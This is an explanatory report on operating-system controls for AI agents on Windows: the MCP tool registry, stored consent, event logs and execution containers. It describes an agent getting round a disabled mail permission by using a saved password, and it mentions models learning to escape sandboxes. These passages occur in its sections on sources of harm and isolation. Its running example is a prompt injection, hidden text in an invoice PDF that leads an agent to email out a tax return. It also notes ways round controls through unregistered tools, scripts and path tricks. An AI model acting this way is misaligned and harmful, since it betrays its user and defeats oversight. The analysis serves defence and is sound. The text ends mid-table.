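# Operating-system controls on AI agents: central policy, consent and audit logs on personal computers

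## How an agent acts on a computer, and where its actions can be checked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal someone has set. On a personal computer, these actions include opening files, running commands, clicking through other applications and sending messages. The makers of Windows and macOS, along with security software companies, try to limit and record these actions through operating-system controls: rules, permission prompts, separate accounts, logs and monitoring tools.

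Permissions on personal computers mostly rest on the assumption that a program does what its developer wrote, so someone who trusts the program can grant it access to a folder without supervising it afterward. An agent's model chooses its actions as it runs instead of following steps its developer wrote in advance. It bases those choices on the text it is given, some of which comes from strangers. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the older arrangement, in which a model without tools could only suggest steps and the user carried them out, opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. That was slow, but a person looked at every step before it happened.

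### One errand, from request to network

Suppose a user asks an agent to collect this month's invoices from the Downloads folder and email a summary to an accountant. The user has already allowed the agent to read Downloads and send email. One of the PDFs contains a line of white text on a white page, invisible to a person, with an instruction to find the user's tax return and send it to another address. The tax return is also in Downloads. If the agent follows the hidden instruction, every step uses a permission the user has granted.

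The user describes the errand in a sentence. The agent harness (the ordinary software around the model that turns its output into actions and returns the results to it) combines that sentence with the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. It then sends all of this to the model, which often runs on a company's remote servers. The user's sentence is the only statement of what the user wants, and most of the components further down the chain never receive it.

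The model produces text and cannot open a file itself. Some of that text takes the form of a tool call, a structured request to run a named function, such as "list the files in Downloads". Whoever runs the model can inspect its inputs and outputs and train it to distrust odd instructions. These measures influence the model's behaviour but do not enforce limits on it. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, point out that models follow instructions only probabilistically. The same randomness makes decisions hard to reproduce, which Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, count as an obstacle to auditing.

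Next the harness receives the tool call. This is the best point on the path to inspect an action, because the user's request, the text of the PDFs and the proposed action are all available in readable form. Some harnesses provide agent hooks, which let outside software inspect a prompt, a tool call or its result. A check here can block an email to an unknown address or ask the user to approve it first.

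The harness can check a tool call before it runs, but not everything the tool does once it is running. If the call is "run this script", the script may take many actions that never reach the harness as tool calls. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that writes a script containing a forbidden command and runs the script later, so a filter that looks for the command among the tool calls does not find it.

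Many tools belong to other programs, called MCP servers, and the agent finds and calls these tools through an open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the custom connection that developers had to build for every new data source. The application containing the model is the host, and a client inside it communicates with the server. In the July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the client can first request a list of the server's capabilities. An action started by the user or the model then passes from the host to the client and on to the server. In the errand, the mail program might run a server with a tool called "send email".

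MCP carries the request and leaves the judging to others. In the edition before that revision, the Model Context Protocol project required hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and conceded in the same document that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. The duty falls on whoever writes the host. (Windows' registry of agent tools moves part of the checking into the operating system.)

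The agent's tools run on top of the operating system. To read a PDF, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes the mechanism that authorises such requests in terms of subjects (users and processes), operations (read, write) and objects (files, network sockets). An operating-system hook is a point where software can inspect, block or log one of these actions before it takes effect. Scripts cannot easily bypass it because they need the same system calls as other programs.

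An event at this level shows only that a certain process, running under a certain account, opened a certain file. If the agent runs under the user's own account, the record may not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. This is one reason Windows has separate accounts and execution containers for agents. The event also doesn't show whether the user wanted the file opened. Research systems that enforce agent policy in the operating system try to narrow this semantic gap.

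Finally, the email leaves the machine. Mail programs normally encrypt the connection, so a firewall can record that the computer contacted the mail provider and how much it sent, but little else (unless the office decrypts its own traffic, as some do). The summary for the accountant and the stolen tax return both go to the user's usual mail provider, so blocking uploads to unfamiliar servers would not stop the theft, and the thief's address is inside the encrypted part. Once the provider has accepted the message, nothing on the computer can reliably get it back.

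### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The white text in the invoice is a prompt injection, which is text in a document, web page or message that an agent reads as data and then follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a similar example: a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes text that the system will later process.

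Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the form's contents separately from the command, so that the database can never treat them as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model predicts the next piece of a single run of text and has no internal boundary between instructions and data. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by scanning for attacks, marking which parts of the text are data, or training the model to rank some instructions above others. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever remove the flaw completely.

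Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users there ran a compiler, a program that translates source code into something the machine can execute. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one day a user entered the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

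Every check passed. In Hardy's phrase, the compiler "serves two masters": it had authority from the user who ran it and from its licence, but no way to specify which one to use for which file. A program that someone else can steer into misusing its legitimate authority has since been called a confused deputy. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user gives the compiler a token for the debugging file, which lets it write only to that file. Knowing the billing file's name is not enough to write to it.

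The agent with the invoices is a deputy in the same position. A capability-like grant would help it a good deal. If it held the right to email the accountant but no general right to send mail, whoever wrote the hidden line would have little to misuse. But somebody has to turn "email a summary to my accountant" into that narrow grant. The compiler's two purposes were fixed in its code, so a programmer could assign the authority for each beforehand. An agent receives its purposes as sentences, mixed in with other people's sentences. This is roughly why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and wants ordinary, non-model safeguards around what the system can do.

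One such safeguard, which he credits to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to limit the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. In the invoice example, the supplier has no right to send mail from the user's account, so an agent that has opened the supplier's PDF could not send the tax return. It could not send the summary either, so ordinary code outside the model would have to send it to an address the user had fixed in advance.

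### Four sources of harm

If a log shows that the agent opened a tax return and then sent an email with an attachment, at least four different things could have happened.

1. The agent made a mistake. It took the tax return for an invoice and attached it. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) warns users about this sort of thing, noting that models sometimes hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs.
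2. The agent followed a prompt injection, as in the running example.
3. The agent pursued something its user did not ask for, with no outsider involved. It might conclude that the accountant ought to have the tax return too. Or it might find its mail permission switched off, look for a saved password and send the message from another account.
4. The user meant harm. On an office computer, an employee tells the agent to send confidential tax papers to a competitor, and the agent does so.

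These categories can overlap. A slip and an unrequested goal can look alike from outside, though an agent that slips does the requested task badly, while one pursuing an unrequested goal may do a different task well. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP's risks, argues that the traditional division between security (defence against attackers) and safety (defence against unintended behaviour) blurs for these systems, since an attacker's document can set off what looks like the system's own misbehaviour. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, sort the dangers by adversary into attackers who inject content, supply-chain attackers who distribute compromised servers, and agents that become unintentional adversaries. A compromised server fits the list above only in part. If its tool descriptions steer the model, the attack is prompt injection,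 but if its own code steals the file, the server is ordinary malicious software and the agent plays almost no part.

It is still useful to distinguish the causes of harmful actions, because a control can work against one and be useless against another. A permission prompt may catch a mistake, but it does nothing about an employee who means harm, since the employee is the one clicking "Allow". Attackers also adapt to the controls in their way, which mistakes don't. Anderson (1972) criticized the computers of his day on these grounds in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. Their designers had assumed a friendly environment in which violations were accidents, so the controls could contain errors but could not withstand a deliberate attack. He also thought there was little chance of adding security afterwards to a system designed without it, which is a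 concern for software that now gives agents broad access to existing desktops.

### Policy, consent, logs and monitoring

Controls on agents do four jobs, and a single product often does several of them.

Enforcing policy means applying a rule that someone set beforehand, without asking anyone at the time. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a preview of policies that let a company's administrators switch agent features on or off across its computers and choose looser settings for some machines, such as developers'. For the invoices, a useful rule would let the agent send attachments only to approved addresses.

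Obtaining consent means asking a person to decide. The system usually stores the person's answer to a permission prompt as a consent record and consults it on later requests. The running example relies on such records. The user agreed to "read Downloads" and "send email" in general, perhaps weeks ago, and was never asked about sending this file to this address.

An audit log is a time-ordered record of actions and decisions, kept for later review. Logging doesn't block any actions, and its usefulness depends on what is recorded. A record of system events might show that a file was opened and a connection made, while a record from the harness could include the text of the PDF and the recipient's address. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls.

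Endpoint security software monitors processes, files and network traffic for signs of attack and can block suspicious activity. Unlike a policy, it relies on detecting patterns, and it can misidentify them. An attacker usually needs several tries, so David C suggests that a run of failed tool calls may be an early warning. The invoice attack might well produce no failed calls, because reading a folder and sending a message are part of the agent's normal work.

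### Anderson's test for an enforcement point

A classic standard for the enforcing part comes from the same 1972 report. Anderson proposed a "reference monitor", a component that checks every attempt by a running program to use a file, a device or another program against what the program's user is allowed to do. He set three conditions for any mechanism that implements it.

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program or a person can alter it, nobody can vouch for its decisions.
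- It must always be invoked, for every program, including the operating system itself.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it, and so assure themselves that it is correct.

The last condition was a response to operating systems of more than 100,000 instructions, which Anderson considered practically impossible to validate. Current operating systems are far larger.

Among the stages of the errand, a kernel check does best on this test. It applies to every system call of the kind it covers, and a program without special privileges cannot normally switch it off. Whether anyone can verify it depends on how much of the surrounding kernel counts as part of the check. A check in the harness could be small and clear, but a script can bypass it, and it is not tamper-proof if the agent can edit the harness's settings file. A language model fails as an enforcement point because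 nobody can verify it and the text it is supposed to guard against can change its behaviour.

The invoice example shows a limit of this test. Anderson requires a program acting on a user's behalf to make only the references that user is authorised to make. The user may read the tax return and may email anyone, so even a flawless reference monitor would check and approve both actions, and the agent could email out the tax return. Anderson described the mechanism as a way to contain running programs and denied that it was a model of secure computing.

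### What counts as oversight

People in this field use the word "oversight" loosely, and companies do the same with related terms. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a design that promises to let users monitor an agent's progress, stay informed at every step and take control at any time. The principles on Microsoft's support page are more demanding. They say that an agent's actions must be containable, its logs should be checkable against a tamper-evident record, and users should be able to review a multi-step plan, approve it and watch it run.

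In this report, oversight means that someone, whether the user, an administrator or a security analyst, can know what the agent is doing, understand it, and stop it in time. The same person must have all three abilities at once, or share them with people they can reach quickly.

In the invoice example, whoever has the information to spot a wrong attachment can easily lack the power or the time to stop the email, and vice versa. An analyst who reads a detailed log on Monday can learn everything about an email sent on Friday, but too late to stop it. The user at the keyboard on Friday can stop the agent, but sees only a notice that it is sending an email, which is what the user asked for. A security program that receives the file event in time may be unable to tell that a tax return is the wrong attachment. The email can be stopped only until the mail provider accepts it, which could easily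 be a few seconds after the agent opens the file.

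## Windows' registry of agent tools: brokered calls, stored consent and event logs

One place to stop the tax return is between the agent and the mail program's MCP server. Normally the agent harness starts the server itself or connects to it over a network, and the two programs exchange messages directly. In November 2025 Microsoft released a preview of the on-device registry, a Windows component that lists the MCP servers available on a computer and passes calls between them and agents. Microsoft calls a registered server an agent connector, and Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) introduced two built-in connectors, for File Explorer and for the system settings.

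The registry grew out of concerns that Microsoft (2025) had raised in May of that year. The company warned that, without isolation, one compromised agent could affect the user's entire session. It added that developers were writing many MCP servers quickly and with little security review, and that a public registry without vetting could be used to spread malware.

In Microsoft's design, all communication between agents and registered connectors, whether remote or on the computer, goes through a proxy that verifies which program is calling, enforces permissions and policies, and logs every interaction. How the proxy does this inside Windows is mostly undocumented, but *ODR* (2026), a study published in March 2026 by the security company Origin, fills in much of the gap. Origin's researchers registered their own test connector on a preview build and followed the calls in a debugger. They traced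 the code but did not attack it, so their findings are good evidence that certain checks exist and run in a certain order on that build, but not that the checks would withstand an attack.

### From the agent to the connector

Windows sets up the diversion through the proxy at registration. An MCP server comes with a small configuration file containing the command that starts it. When someone installs a packaged connector, Windows replaces that command with one that starts the registry's own program, `odr.exe`, and gives it the connector's name. An agent that looks up the connector and runs the listed command therefore starts the proxy. Origin found eleven connectors already on the preview build, including ones for searching files, arranging windows and operating the Magnifier.

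The proxy then identifies the caller by taking the calling process's ID and tracing back through the programs that launched it. A built-in list rules out Command Prompt, PowerShell, Explorer and the Windows sign-in process as callers. Origin doesn't explain the list, but these programs routinely start other programs, so a user who saw PowerShell named in a prompt would learn little about which agent was requesting access. For an acceptable caller, the proxy collects the signing certificate, the product and company names, and the package identity if there is one. In Origin's test, the caller was WinDbg, Microsoft's debugger, because the researchers had launched the registry from it.

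This identifies only the program, so two unrelated tasks that a user gives the same agent look the same at this stage.

For a remote connector, the proxy next checks whether an administrator's policy has disabled remote connectors, which are allowed by default. If the caller is running as SYSTEM, the powerful account Windows uses for its own services, the proxy skips the remaining checks and lets the call through. A "bypass" setting also ends the checks, but only for connectors without an MSIX package, the Windows app format that gives a program a signed identity. Otherwise, the proxy reads the connector's manifest and requires a valid list of its tools, declared in advance.

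That requirement could protect against a malicious server that behaves well at first and later changes its tool descriptions to steer the model. If the registry uses the manifest to answer an agent's request for the list of tools, the agent gets the descriptions that the publisher signed.

The four central policies behind these checks give administrators only coarse control, because each applies to a whole device. Microsoft's policy reference lists one setting for the minimum security level of connectors, with the values "user in control", "restricted" and "bypass". The other three cover connectors, remote connectors and agent workspaces, and each can leave the choice to the user, force the feature on or force it off. An administrator can use these settings to keep remote connectors off the accounts department's computers, but not to limit attachments to approved addresses. Companies have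 some finer control over installation, since they can use Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, to choose which packaged connectors to deploy.

If policy allows the call, the proxy sends a consent request to a separate Windows service, the Capability Access Manager, which accepts such requests only from SYSTEM or from Windows' own AI components. Origin found that the service receives the user's identity, the name of the calling program and the name of the connector. If no stored answer settles the request, Windows shows a dialog and returns the user's choice to the service.

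That list doesn't include the tool's name or arguments. The proxy relays the agent's messages, so it could read "send email", the recipient's address and the attachment. This gives it most of the advantages of a check in the harness, but the consent check uses none of them. The order of calls in Origin's traces also suggests that the check happens before the agent has called any tool, while the registry is filtering its list of connectors for the caller. The user consents to a connection between two programs rather than to individual calls.

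Finally, the connector starts. The proxy runs under the invoking user's account, but a packaged connector runs in a separate Windows session under an agent account, with no direct access to the user's files, credentials or open windows. The proxy passes the agent's request to the connector and returns the result to the agent, and Windows logs events as this happens.

### The consent database

Windows stores the user's answers to consent prompts in a database that only SYSTEM can open. Origin found that it has tables for users, clients (the calling programs) and servers, and a consent table that links them. In testing, one consent entry had the value 2, which makes Windows ask again on the next request and seems to correspond to "allow once". When the researchers chose "always allow", the value changed to 0, which makes the consent check return immediately without further checks.

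Locking the file away from ordinary programs is a real improvement on keeping permissions in a settings file that the agent can edit. An agent running under the user's account cannot write itself a 0. An administrator can usually obtain SYSTEM rights, though, so this protection is weaker on a computer where the user, and anything the user runs with elevated rights, is an administrator. (On builds where Microsoft hasn't switched the database on, Windows stores the answers in its general settings store instead.)

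Suppose the user chose "always allow" in March, when the agent first needed the mail connector, and the invoice with the white text arrives in June. The service finds the 0 and lets the agent connect. The user sees no prompt in June, and the March prompt could not have mentioned a tax return. On its support page, Microsoft sets the goal that users approve all queries for their data and the actions taken, but in its announcement it promises a prompt on the "first occurrence". These statements are compatible only if one approval can count for everything that follows. Asking every time would close this gap, but people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them.

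It is also unclear how much access an "always allow" answer grants. When the user agrees, the service updates the entry for that combination of client and server, a "global" consent for the client and another for the server. Origin's database contained only one client, and Origin does not report testing whether a stored answer for one connector affects the same program's access to others.

### What a reviewer could reconstruct

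Windows programs can publish events through a built-in system called Event Tracing for Windows, and other software can collect them. After a consent check, the registry publishes an event named MCPConsentOutcome. The event has five fields besides a privacy tag, and Origin reports what each contained in its trace.

| Field | Content in Origin's trace |
|---|---|
| Activity number | 0 |
| Client | WinDbg |
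| Server | Origin's test connector |
| Outcome | "Allowed" |
| Message | Empty |

The activity number, which programmers commonly use to link events from the same piece of work, was zero here. The outcome "Allowed" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the user had just clicked a button or that the service had found an old answer in the database. A different set of events from the Capability Access Manager might settle that, because it includes an event for an answered prompt.

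Origin found about two dozen further events from the registry, including events for calling a tool, registering a tool and starting the registry. It doesn't describe the fields of the tool-call events. Those fields may well include the tool's name or arguments, but the published evidence doesn't confirm this.

A reviewer can't link a consent to a task from the consent event alone, and would have to match events by program, connector and time. This works fairly well if the user clicked "allow once" ten seconds before the agent sent the email. With "always allow", the click may have come months earlier, and it covers every task since then. Fuller tool-call events would help show what the agent did, but they would probably still lack the user's request to "email a summary to my accountant", which an ordinary tool call doesn't include. To make the link reliable, the harness would have to assign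 each task a number and pass it with every call, so that the registry could record it in both consent and tool-call events. A field for such a number exists, but it was empty in Origin's trace.

The privacy tag on the event marks it as data about product and service performance, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that Microsoft designed the event more for measuring how the feature behaves than for investigating incidents. Microsoft separately promises administrators event logs that list connector invocations, errors and changes to the registry. Origin considers the logging more than sufficient. That seems fair for a security analyst who wants to know which programs used which connectors, but the logging is of little help to someone trying to work out why a tax return left the organization.

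### Six folders, one answer

Permission to use a connector does not include access to the user's files, which Windows asks about separately. In the first version of the preview, however, turning on the experimental agent features gave agents that needed files read and write access to the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. The way to limit this access was to turn the features off. Only an administrator could turn them on, but doing so turned them on for everyone who used the computer.

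In December 2025 Microsoft added a setting for each agent on newer preview builds. A user can always allow the agent to access the folders, have Windows ask every time, or never allow access. Each choice still covers all six folders together. The user with the invoices, who wants to share only a few files in Downloads, has to share all of Downloads, along with Documents and the family photographs. Permanent access to six folders is hard to reconcile with the principle, stated on the same support page, that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound".

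The consent database has separate tables for resources and operations. In March 2026, Origin found that the tables supported only one option each, "Files" and "KnownFolders". Microsoft could presumably add finer permissions, such as access to individual folders or read-only access, without redesigning the database.

File consent is also broad because Windows grants it to the host app, the application that contains the model. According to Microsoft's page on containment, once the user agrees, every server that the host uses can reach the files. A user who approves access so that the host can sort invoices gives the same access to a weather connector that the host uses. Connectors in the agent session can also use the internet, so a malicious weather connector could read the user's tax return and upload it without having to trick the model.

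The host is often an ordinary desktop program running under the user's account, so it can already open whatever the user can open. The folder setting controls what Windows shares with the agent's separate account and does not restrict the host's access. Someone who selects "never allow" for an agent could easily believe that the setting also restricts the host.

### Tools that never register

These controls apply only to tools that go through the registry, and Windows does not require tools to do so. Origin notes this in passing, but it is probably the design's most important limitation. According to Microsoft's documentation on registration and containment, what happens to a tool depends on how it gets onto the computer.

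| How the agent gets the tool | Calls go through the registry | Tool runs under an agent account |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged app with a signed identity | Yes | Yes |
| Directly installed MCP bundle, default settings | No | No |
| Directly installed MCP bundle, with protections reduced | Yes | No |
| Remote server registered by hand | Yes | Does not apply, since it runs elsewhere |
| Server that the agent harness starts itself | No | No, unless the harness arranges something similar |

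An MCP bundle is a single file containing a server and its description. Windows cannot run such a bundle in the contained session, so the registry leaves it out by default. An agent that supports bundles can still start it directly, under the user's account and with no entry in the registry's logs. To get the bundle's calls into those logs, the user has to turn on "Reduce protections for agent connectors", which lets the registry include bundles. Microsoft intends this setting for testing and warns that it may expose the device to additional threats.

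Microsoft could loosen the entry requirements so that more tools register and more calls pass through the proxy, but a listing would then be weaker evidence that a tool is safe. It has chosen strict requirements, which make the listed tools safer but leave carelessly built ones outside the registry, where the controls are weakest. Microsoft hopes that developers will meet these requirements, and any compatible agent can find a registered connector without custom work. That gives honest developers a good reason to register, but it won't persuade attackers or hobbyists whose servers already work.

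Agents can also work without MCP. Many programming agents run commands in a terminal, and a script that copies a file does not go through the registry.

### Does it have to be the operating system?

In its November 2025 announcement, Microsoft argues that this infrastructure "can't be delivered through middleware or applications alone" and needs integration with the operating system for security, consent and control.

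The case for putting these controls in the operating system is partly convincing. An application can show a prompt and keep a log, but if it runs under the user's account, another program under that account can often edit its settings or delete its log. Usually only the operating system can run a connector under a different account, keep the consent database out of the agent's reach, and apply a company's policy to agents from a dozen makers. Few users would want to learn a separate permissions page for each agent.

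But this argument shows only that the operating system is necessary, and Anderson's second condition is stricter. A reference monitor must always be invoked, for every program, including the operating system itself. The registry's proxy is invoked only when an agent chooses a registered connector, so it doesn't meet the condition for unregistered servers or terminal commands. By design, it also doesn't meet it for callers running as SYSTEM. The exception for everything unregistered is serious. The SYSTEM exception matters little in practice, because a program with that much power has easier ways to do harm.

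Microsoft could not easily fix this by blocking unregistered servers. To Windows, an MCP server is a program that exchanges text with another program, as many harmless programs do. Windows can, however, recognise when a process tries to open a file. Each time, the kernel checks the process's account against the file's access list, whether or not the process uses MCP. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes using these access lists to keep agents in their workspace from reaching files they have no right to access.

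For a contained connector, Windows' older file permission check enforces most of the limits. If the agent account has no right to Documents, the connector cannot open Documents, even if the proxy has a bug. The registry places connectors in that separate account, collects the user's answers, and produces a record with names a person can recognise. None of this applies to an agent that runs under the user's own account and brings its own tools, and such an agent passes the file check because it has the user's rights.

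Companies can narrow the gap with two Microsoft controls that someone with a personal laptop doesn't have. App Control for Business, a Windows feature that lets only verified programs run, can stop an unapproved server that comes as its own program. A server written as a script is harder to stop, because it may run in a common interpreter that the company has approved. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) reports that Intune gained a preview feature in November 2026 that finds unapproved agents on managed computers and can cut those computers off from company data.

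### User Transparency and Consent

A broader Microsoft plan could eventually cover some of the tools that the registry misses. In February 2026 Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) promised smartphone-style prompts whenever an app tries to use sensitive resources, such as files, the camera or the microphone, or to install other unintended software. Users would be able to see which apps have access and withdraw it. The plan responds to a long-standing complaint that ordinary apps override people's settings and install extra programs without asking, but it also covers AI agents, which Microsoft said it would hold to higher standards of transparency.

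For agents, the main difference from the registry is that a prompt tied to the file itself would apply to the host app under the user's account and to an unregistered server, so it would come much closer to always being invoked. The user would still be deciding whether a program may access a resource, and the user with the invoices would say yes because the agent does need to read files.

A companion plan, Windows Baseline Security Mode, would by default let only properly signed apps, services and drivers run, though users and administrators could grant exceptions. Microsoft gave no dates for either plan. It said it would begin by showing people how apps and agents behave, and that well-behaved existing apps would continue to work.

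The first pieces appeared in test builds in August 2026. Until then, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 is getting a much-needed change to privacy settings*, Windows had individual camera and microphone permissions for apps from the Microsoft Store but a single switch for all traditional desktop programs. The new builds let testers set these permissions for each desktop program and show a prompt the first time a program requests access. According to the release notes in Windows Central's *Microsoft is finally updating one of Windows 11’s oldest dialog boxes*, programs that rely on shared system components or run inside a browser may appear under an unexpected name. This matters for agents because many MCP servers are scripts that run in a shared interpreter, so a prompt could plausibly name the interpreter and leave the user unable to tell which tool is requesting access.

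### Shipped and unshipped by late 2026

Very little of this had clearly reached ordinary Windows users. The registry went into public preview in November 2025, and in June 2026 Microsoft's page for its command-line tool still described the product as pre-release. It is unclear whether the registry left preview later that year. As of April 2026, the central policies for connectors and workspaces worked only on preview builds of Windows, and only on the Enterprise, Education and IoT Enterprise editions, not Pro, which many small offices use. Microsoft's reference list of policies also included one for removing its Copilot app, which already worked on released versions of Windows, including Pro.

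In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) presented another layer of control, execution containers, which limit a process or session whether or not its tools are registered.

The permissions for desktop programs moved from the experimental channel to the beta channel on 30 October 2026, according to Centrum.cz's *Microsoft napravuje nedostatek Windows 11. Programům půjde jednotlivě zakázat mikrofon i kameru*, and were still available only to people in Microsoft's testing programme. The per-program permissions in the August and October builds covered the camera, the microphone and location, but not files, which an agent reading invoices needs most. In late November, *Windows 11 will finally tell you which essential security protections your PC is missing* (Huculak, 2026) described a security baseline that checks whether essential protections are active and reports the missing ones. Microsoft was still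 testing the baseline, which was apparently part of the February plan.

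## Separate accounts and execution containers for agents in Windows

What a program may do in Windows depends largely on the account it runs under. When a user starts an agent, Windows gives the agent's process an access token, a record that identifies the user's account, and every program the agent launches normally gets a copy. When an agent starts PowerShell or Python, that program can therefore reach whatever the user can, as IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* (2026) points out.

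Windows also takes the account name in its security log from that token. If an office logs file access, the entry for an opened tax return shows the user's account whether the user or the agent opened it. The entry also gives the program's name, which helps if only the agent uses that program, but not if the program is PowerShell and the office's technicians use it too. If the computer logged every program launch, an analyst can sometimes work out which program launched which, but even that fails if the agent saves a script and the user runs it days later.

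An agent account is a user account that belongs to the agent. The agent's actions appear in the log under its own name, and Windows can block it from files that the user can open. In October 2025, Microsoft compared this to sharing a computer with family or coworkers, where each person can access only the folders shared with them.

The separation applies only on the computer, though. In the invoice errand, the agent sends the message from the user's own mailbox, so the mail provider's records list the user as the sender.

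### The agent workspace of 2025

Microsoft first offered agent accounts to ordinary users as part of the agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop. It announced the workspace along with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls in desktop applications. The feature was off by default, and Windows created the agent account only when someone turned it on. The agent had a standard account without administrator rights.

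The agent could work on its own desktop while the user kept working on theirs, and it had only a limited view of what the user was doing. The user could watch its progress and take over, and Copilot Actions might ask for approval before a sensitive step. The agent could open the personal folders that Windows shared with it, as well as anything on the computer that every account could access.

Microsoft also said that the workspace relied on recognised security boundaries, which it would defend under its usual servicing rules. That means it would treat a way out of the workspace as a vulnerability to fix. Outside researchers can hold the company to this commitment, but it isn't evidence that the workspace contains agents reliably.

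A second desktop suits an agent that fills in forms for an hour, but it is inconvenient for a programming agent that runs a short test every few seconds using the programmer's own folders and tools.

### How an execution container works

At its Build conference in June 2026, Microsoft released an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), software that lets developers choose between several kinds of isolation and describe the limits in a common format. Some agent makers had already built their own isolation. OpenAI's programming agent Codex used the sandboxing tools in macOS and Linux, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork ran its agent inside a full Linux virtual machine.

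Microsoft published the code for MXC, which Holmwood (2026) examined for Origin in *MXC Internals*. A developer writes a configuration file that specifies a command, the folders it may read, the folders it may change, and its network and desktop permissions. MXC picks an isolation mechanism, translates the file into settings for that mechanism, runs the command and returns the output.

The lightest option is process isolation. On Windows it uses AppContainer, an older feature that runs a program with almost no access until someone grants it more. MXC creates an identity for the container, attaches the permitted capabilities (such as internet access) and starts the program in a suspended state. It then applies the limits on the clipboard, the desktop and simulated keystrokes before letting the program run, so the program never runs without its restrictions.

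How MXC restricts access to files depends on the version of Windows. In the June code, the preferred method passed the whole policy to a new Windows function, which set up the container in a single call. Where that function was missing, a standard build instead edited the permissions on the user's files to grant or deny access to the container's identity. This fallback was fairly fragile because MXC had to undo every edit afterwards, and it kept a record of the edits so that it could clean up after a crash.

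With session isolation, MXC has Windows create a new user account for the agent, shares the requested folders with that account, starts a session and runs the program there. At the end it stops the session and removes the account. The new account has no access to the user's profile, personal settings or stored secrets, because Windows already keeps one user's secrets from another.

A fresh account for every run could let a reviewer tell apart two tasks by the same agent, which isn't possible with Windows' registry of agent tools. Windows deletes the accounts afterwards, so somebody would have to keep a list of which account belonged to which task.

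Holmwood also found that Microsoft had added a filter to the session code as an emergency fix. It drops requests to share whole drives, the Windows folder and a few other top-level locations. When MXC shares a folder with the agent's account, the permission extends to everything beneath it, so sharing the C: drive would share nearly the whole computer. The filter compares text, and the programmers acknowledge in a comment that a shortened folder name or a link can get past it and that the proper fix belongs in Windows itself.

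The details above describe a preview, and Microsoft warned on the project's page against treating any MXC profile as a security boundary yet. It knew of cases where the software generated policies that were too permissive. Holmwood documented how Microsoft built the isolation but did not test whether it holds. Microsoft declared MXC generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026, which shows that the company considers it ready for use but does not replace published testing of whether the isolation can be broken.

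### What each kind of isolation separates

Microsoft's June plan includes process and session isolation and two stronger options. The first is a micro-VM, a small virtual machine that starts faster and uses less memory than a full one. The second is Windows 365 for Agents, which gives the agent a cloud PC, a Windows computer that runs in Microsoft's data centres.

| | Files | Network | Desktop, clipboard and input | Kernel | Cost in convenience |
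|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Only the folders in the policy | Policy can block or limit it | Same desktop, but policy can block the clipboard and simulated input | Shared with the user's programs | Low, until the agent needs a folder nobody listed |
| Session isolation | The agent account's own files, plus shared folders | A separate account sets no limit by itself | Separate | Shared with the user's programs | Someone has to share each folder, and the agent can't use windows the user has open |
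| Micro-VM | Only what the developer passes in | Depends on the configuration | Separate | Its own | More memory and upkeep |
| Cloud PC | None of the files on the user's computer | Depends on the company's settings | Separate | On another machine | The work has to be available in the cloud, and the company has to manage another computer |

The kernel column matters because process and session isolation share a kernel with everything else on the computer. A flaw in that kernel could let a contained program take over the computer, whereas a program in a micro-VM would also have to break through the hypervisor, the layer that keeps virtual machines apart. Microsoft says it is adding micro-VMs because research shows that language models are developing the ability to escape sandboxes. The micro-VM option was still experimental in October 2026, according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les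 agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*.

Strong kernel isolation doesn't limit network access. The June code also included Windows Sandbox, a complete virtual machine that Windows discards after use, and MXC started it with networking on. An agent in the sandbox couldn't damage anything on the user's computer outside the folders shared with it, but it could send the contents of those folders anywhere.

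The cloud PC suits companies best. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's new cloud PCs place AI agents under enterprise controls* describes it as a way to automate old applications that have no programming interface, which the agent has to operate through their windows and buttons. Microsoft argues that an attacker who takes over the agent gets a disposable machine. The attacker would also get any company data the agent was using there, which in an accounts department may be more valuable than the machine.

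A further kind of container serves agents that need Linux tools, and runs through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL).

### A policy for the invoices

Suppose a developer puts the whole invoice agent in a process container, including its mail tool, with the following limits. (The wording is simplified, and the addresses are invented.)

- Read only: the user's Downloads folder
- Read and write: a new folder called Invoice summary
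- Network: `models.example`, where the language model runs, and `mail.example`, the user's mail provider
- Clipboard and simulated input: off

The white text in the PDF is meant to make the agent steal the tax return. The table includes a few other actions an agent might attempt by mistake or on its own initiative.

| Attempted step | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the tax return in Downloads | Goes through |
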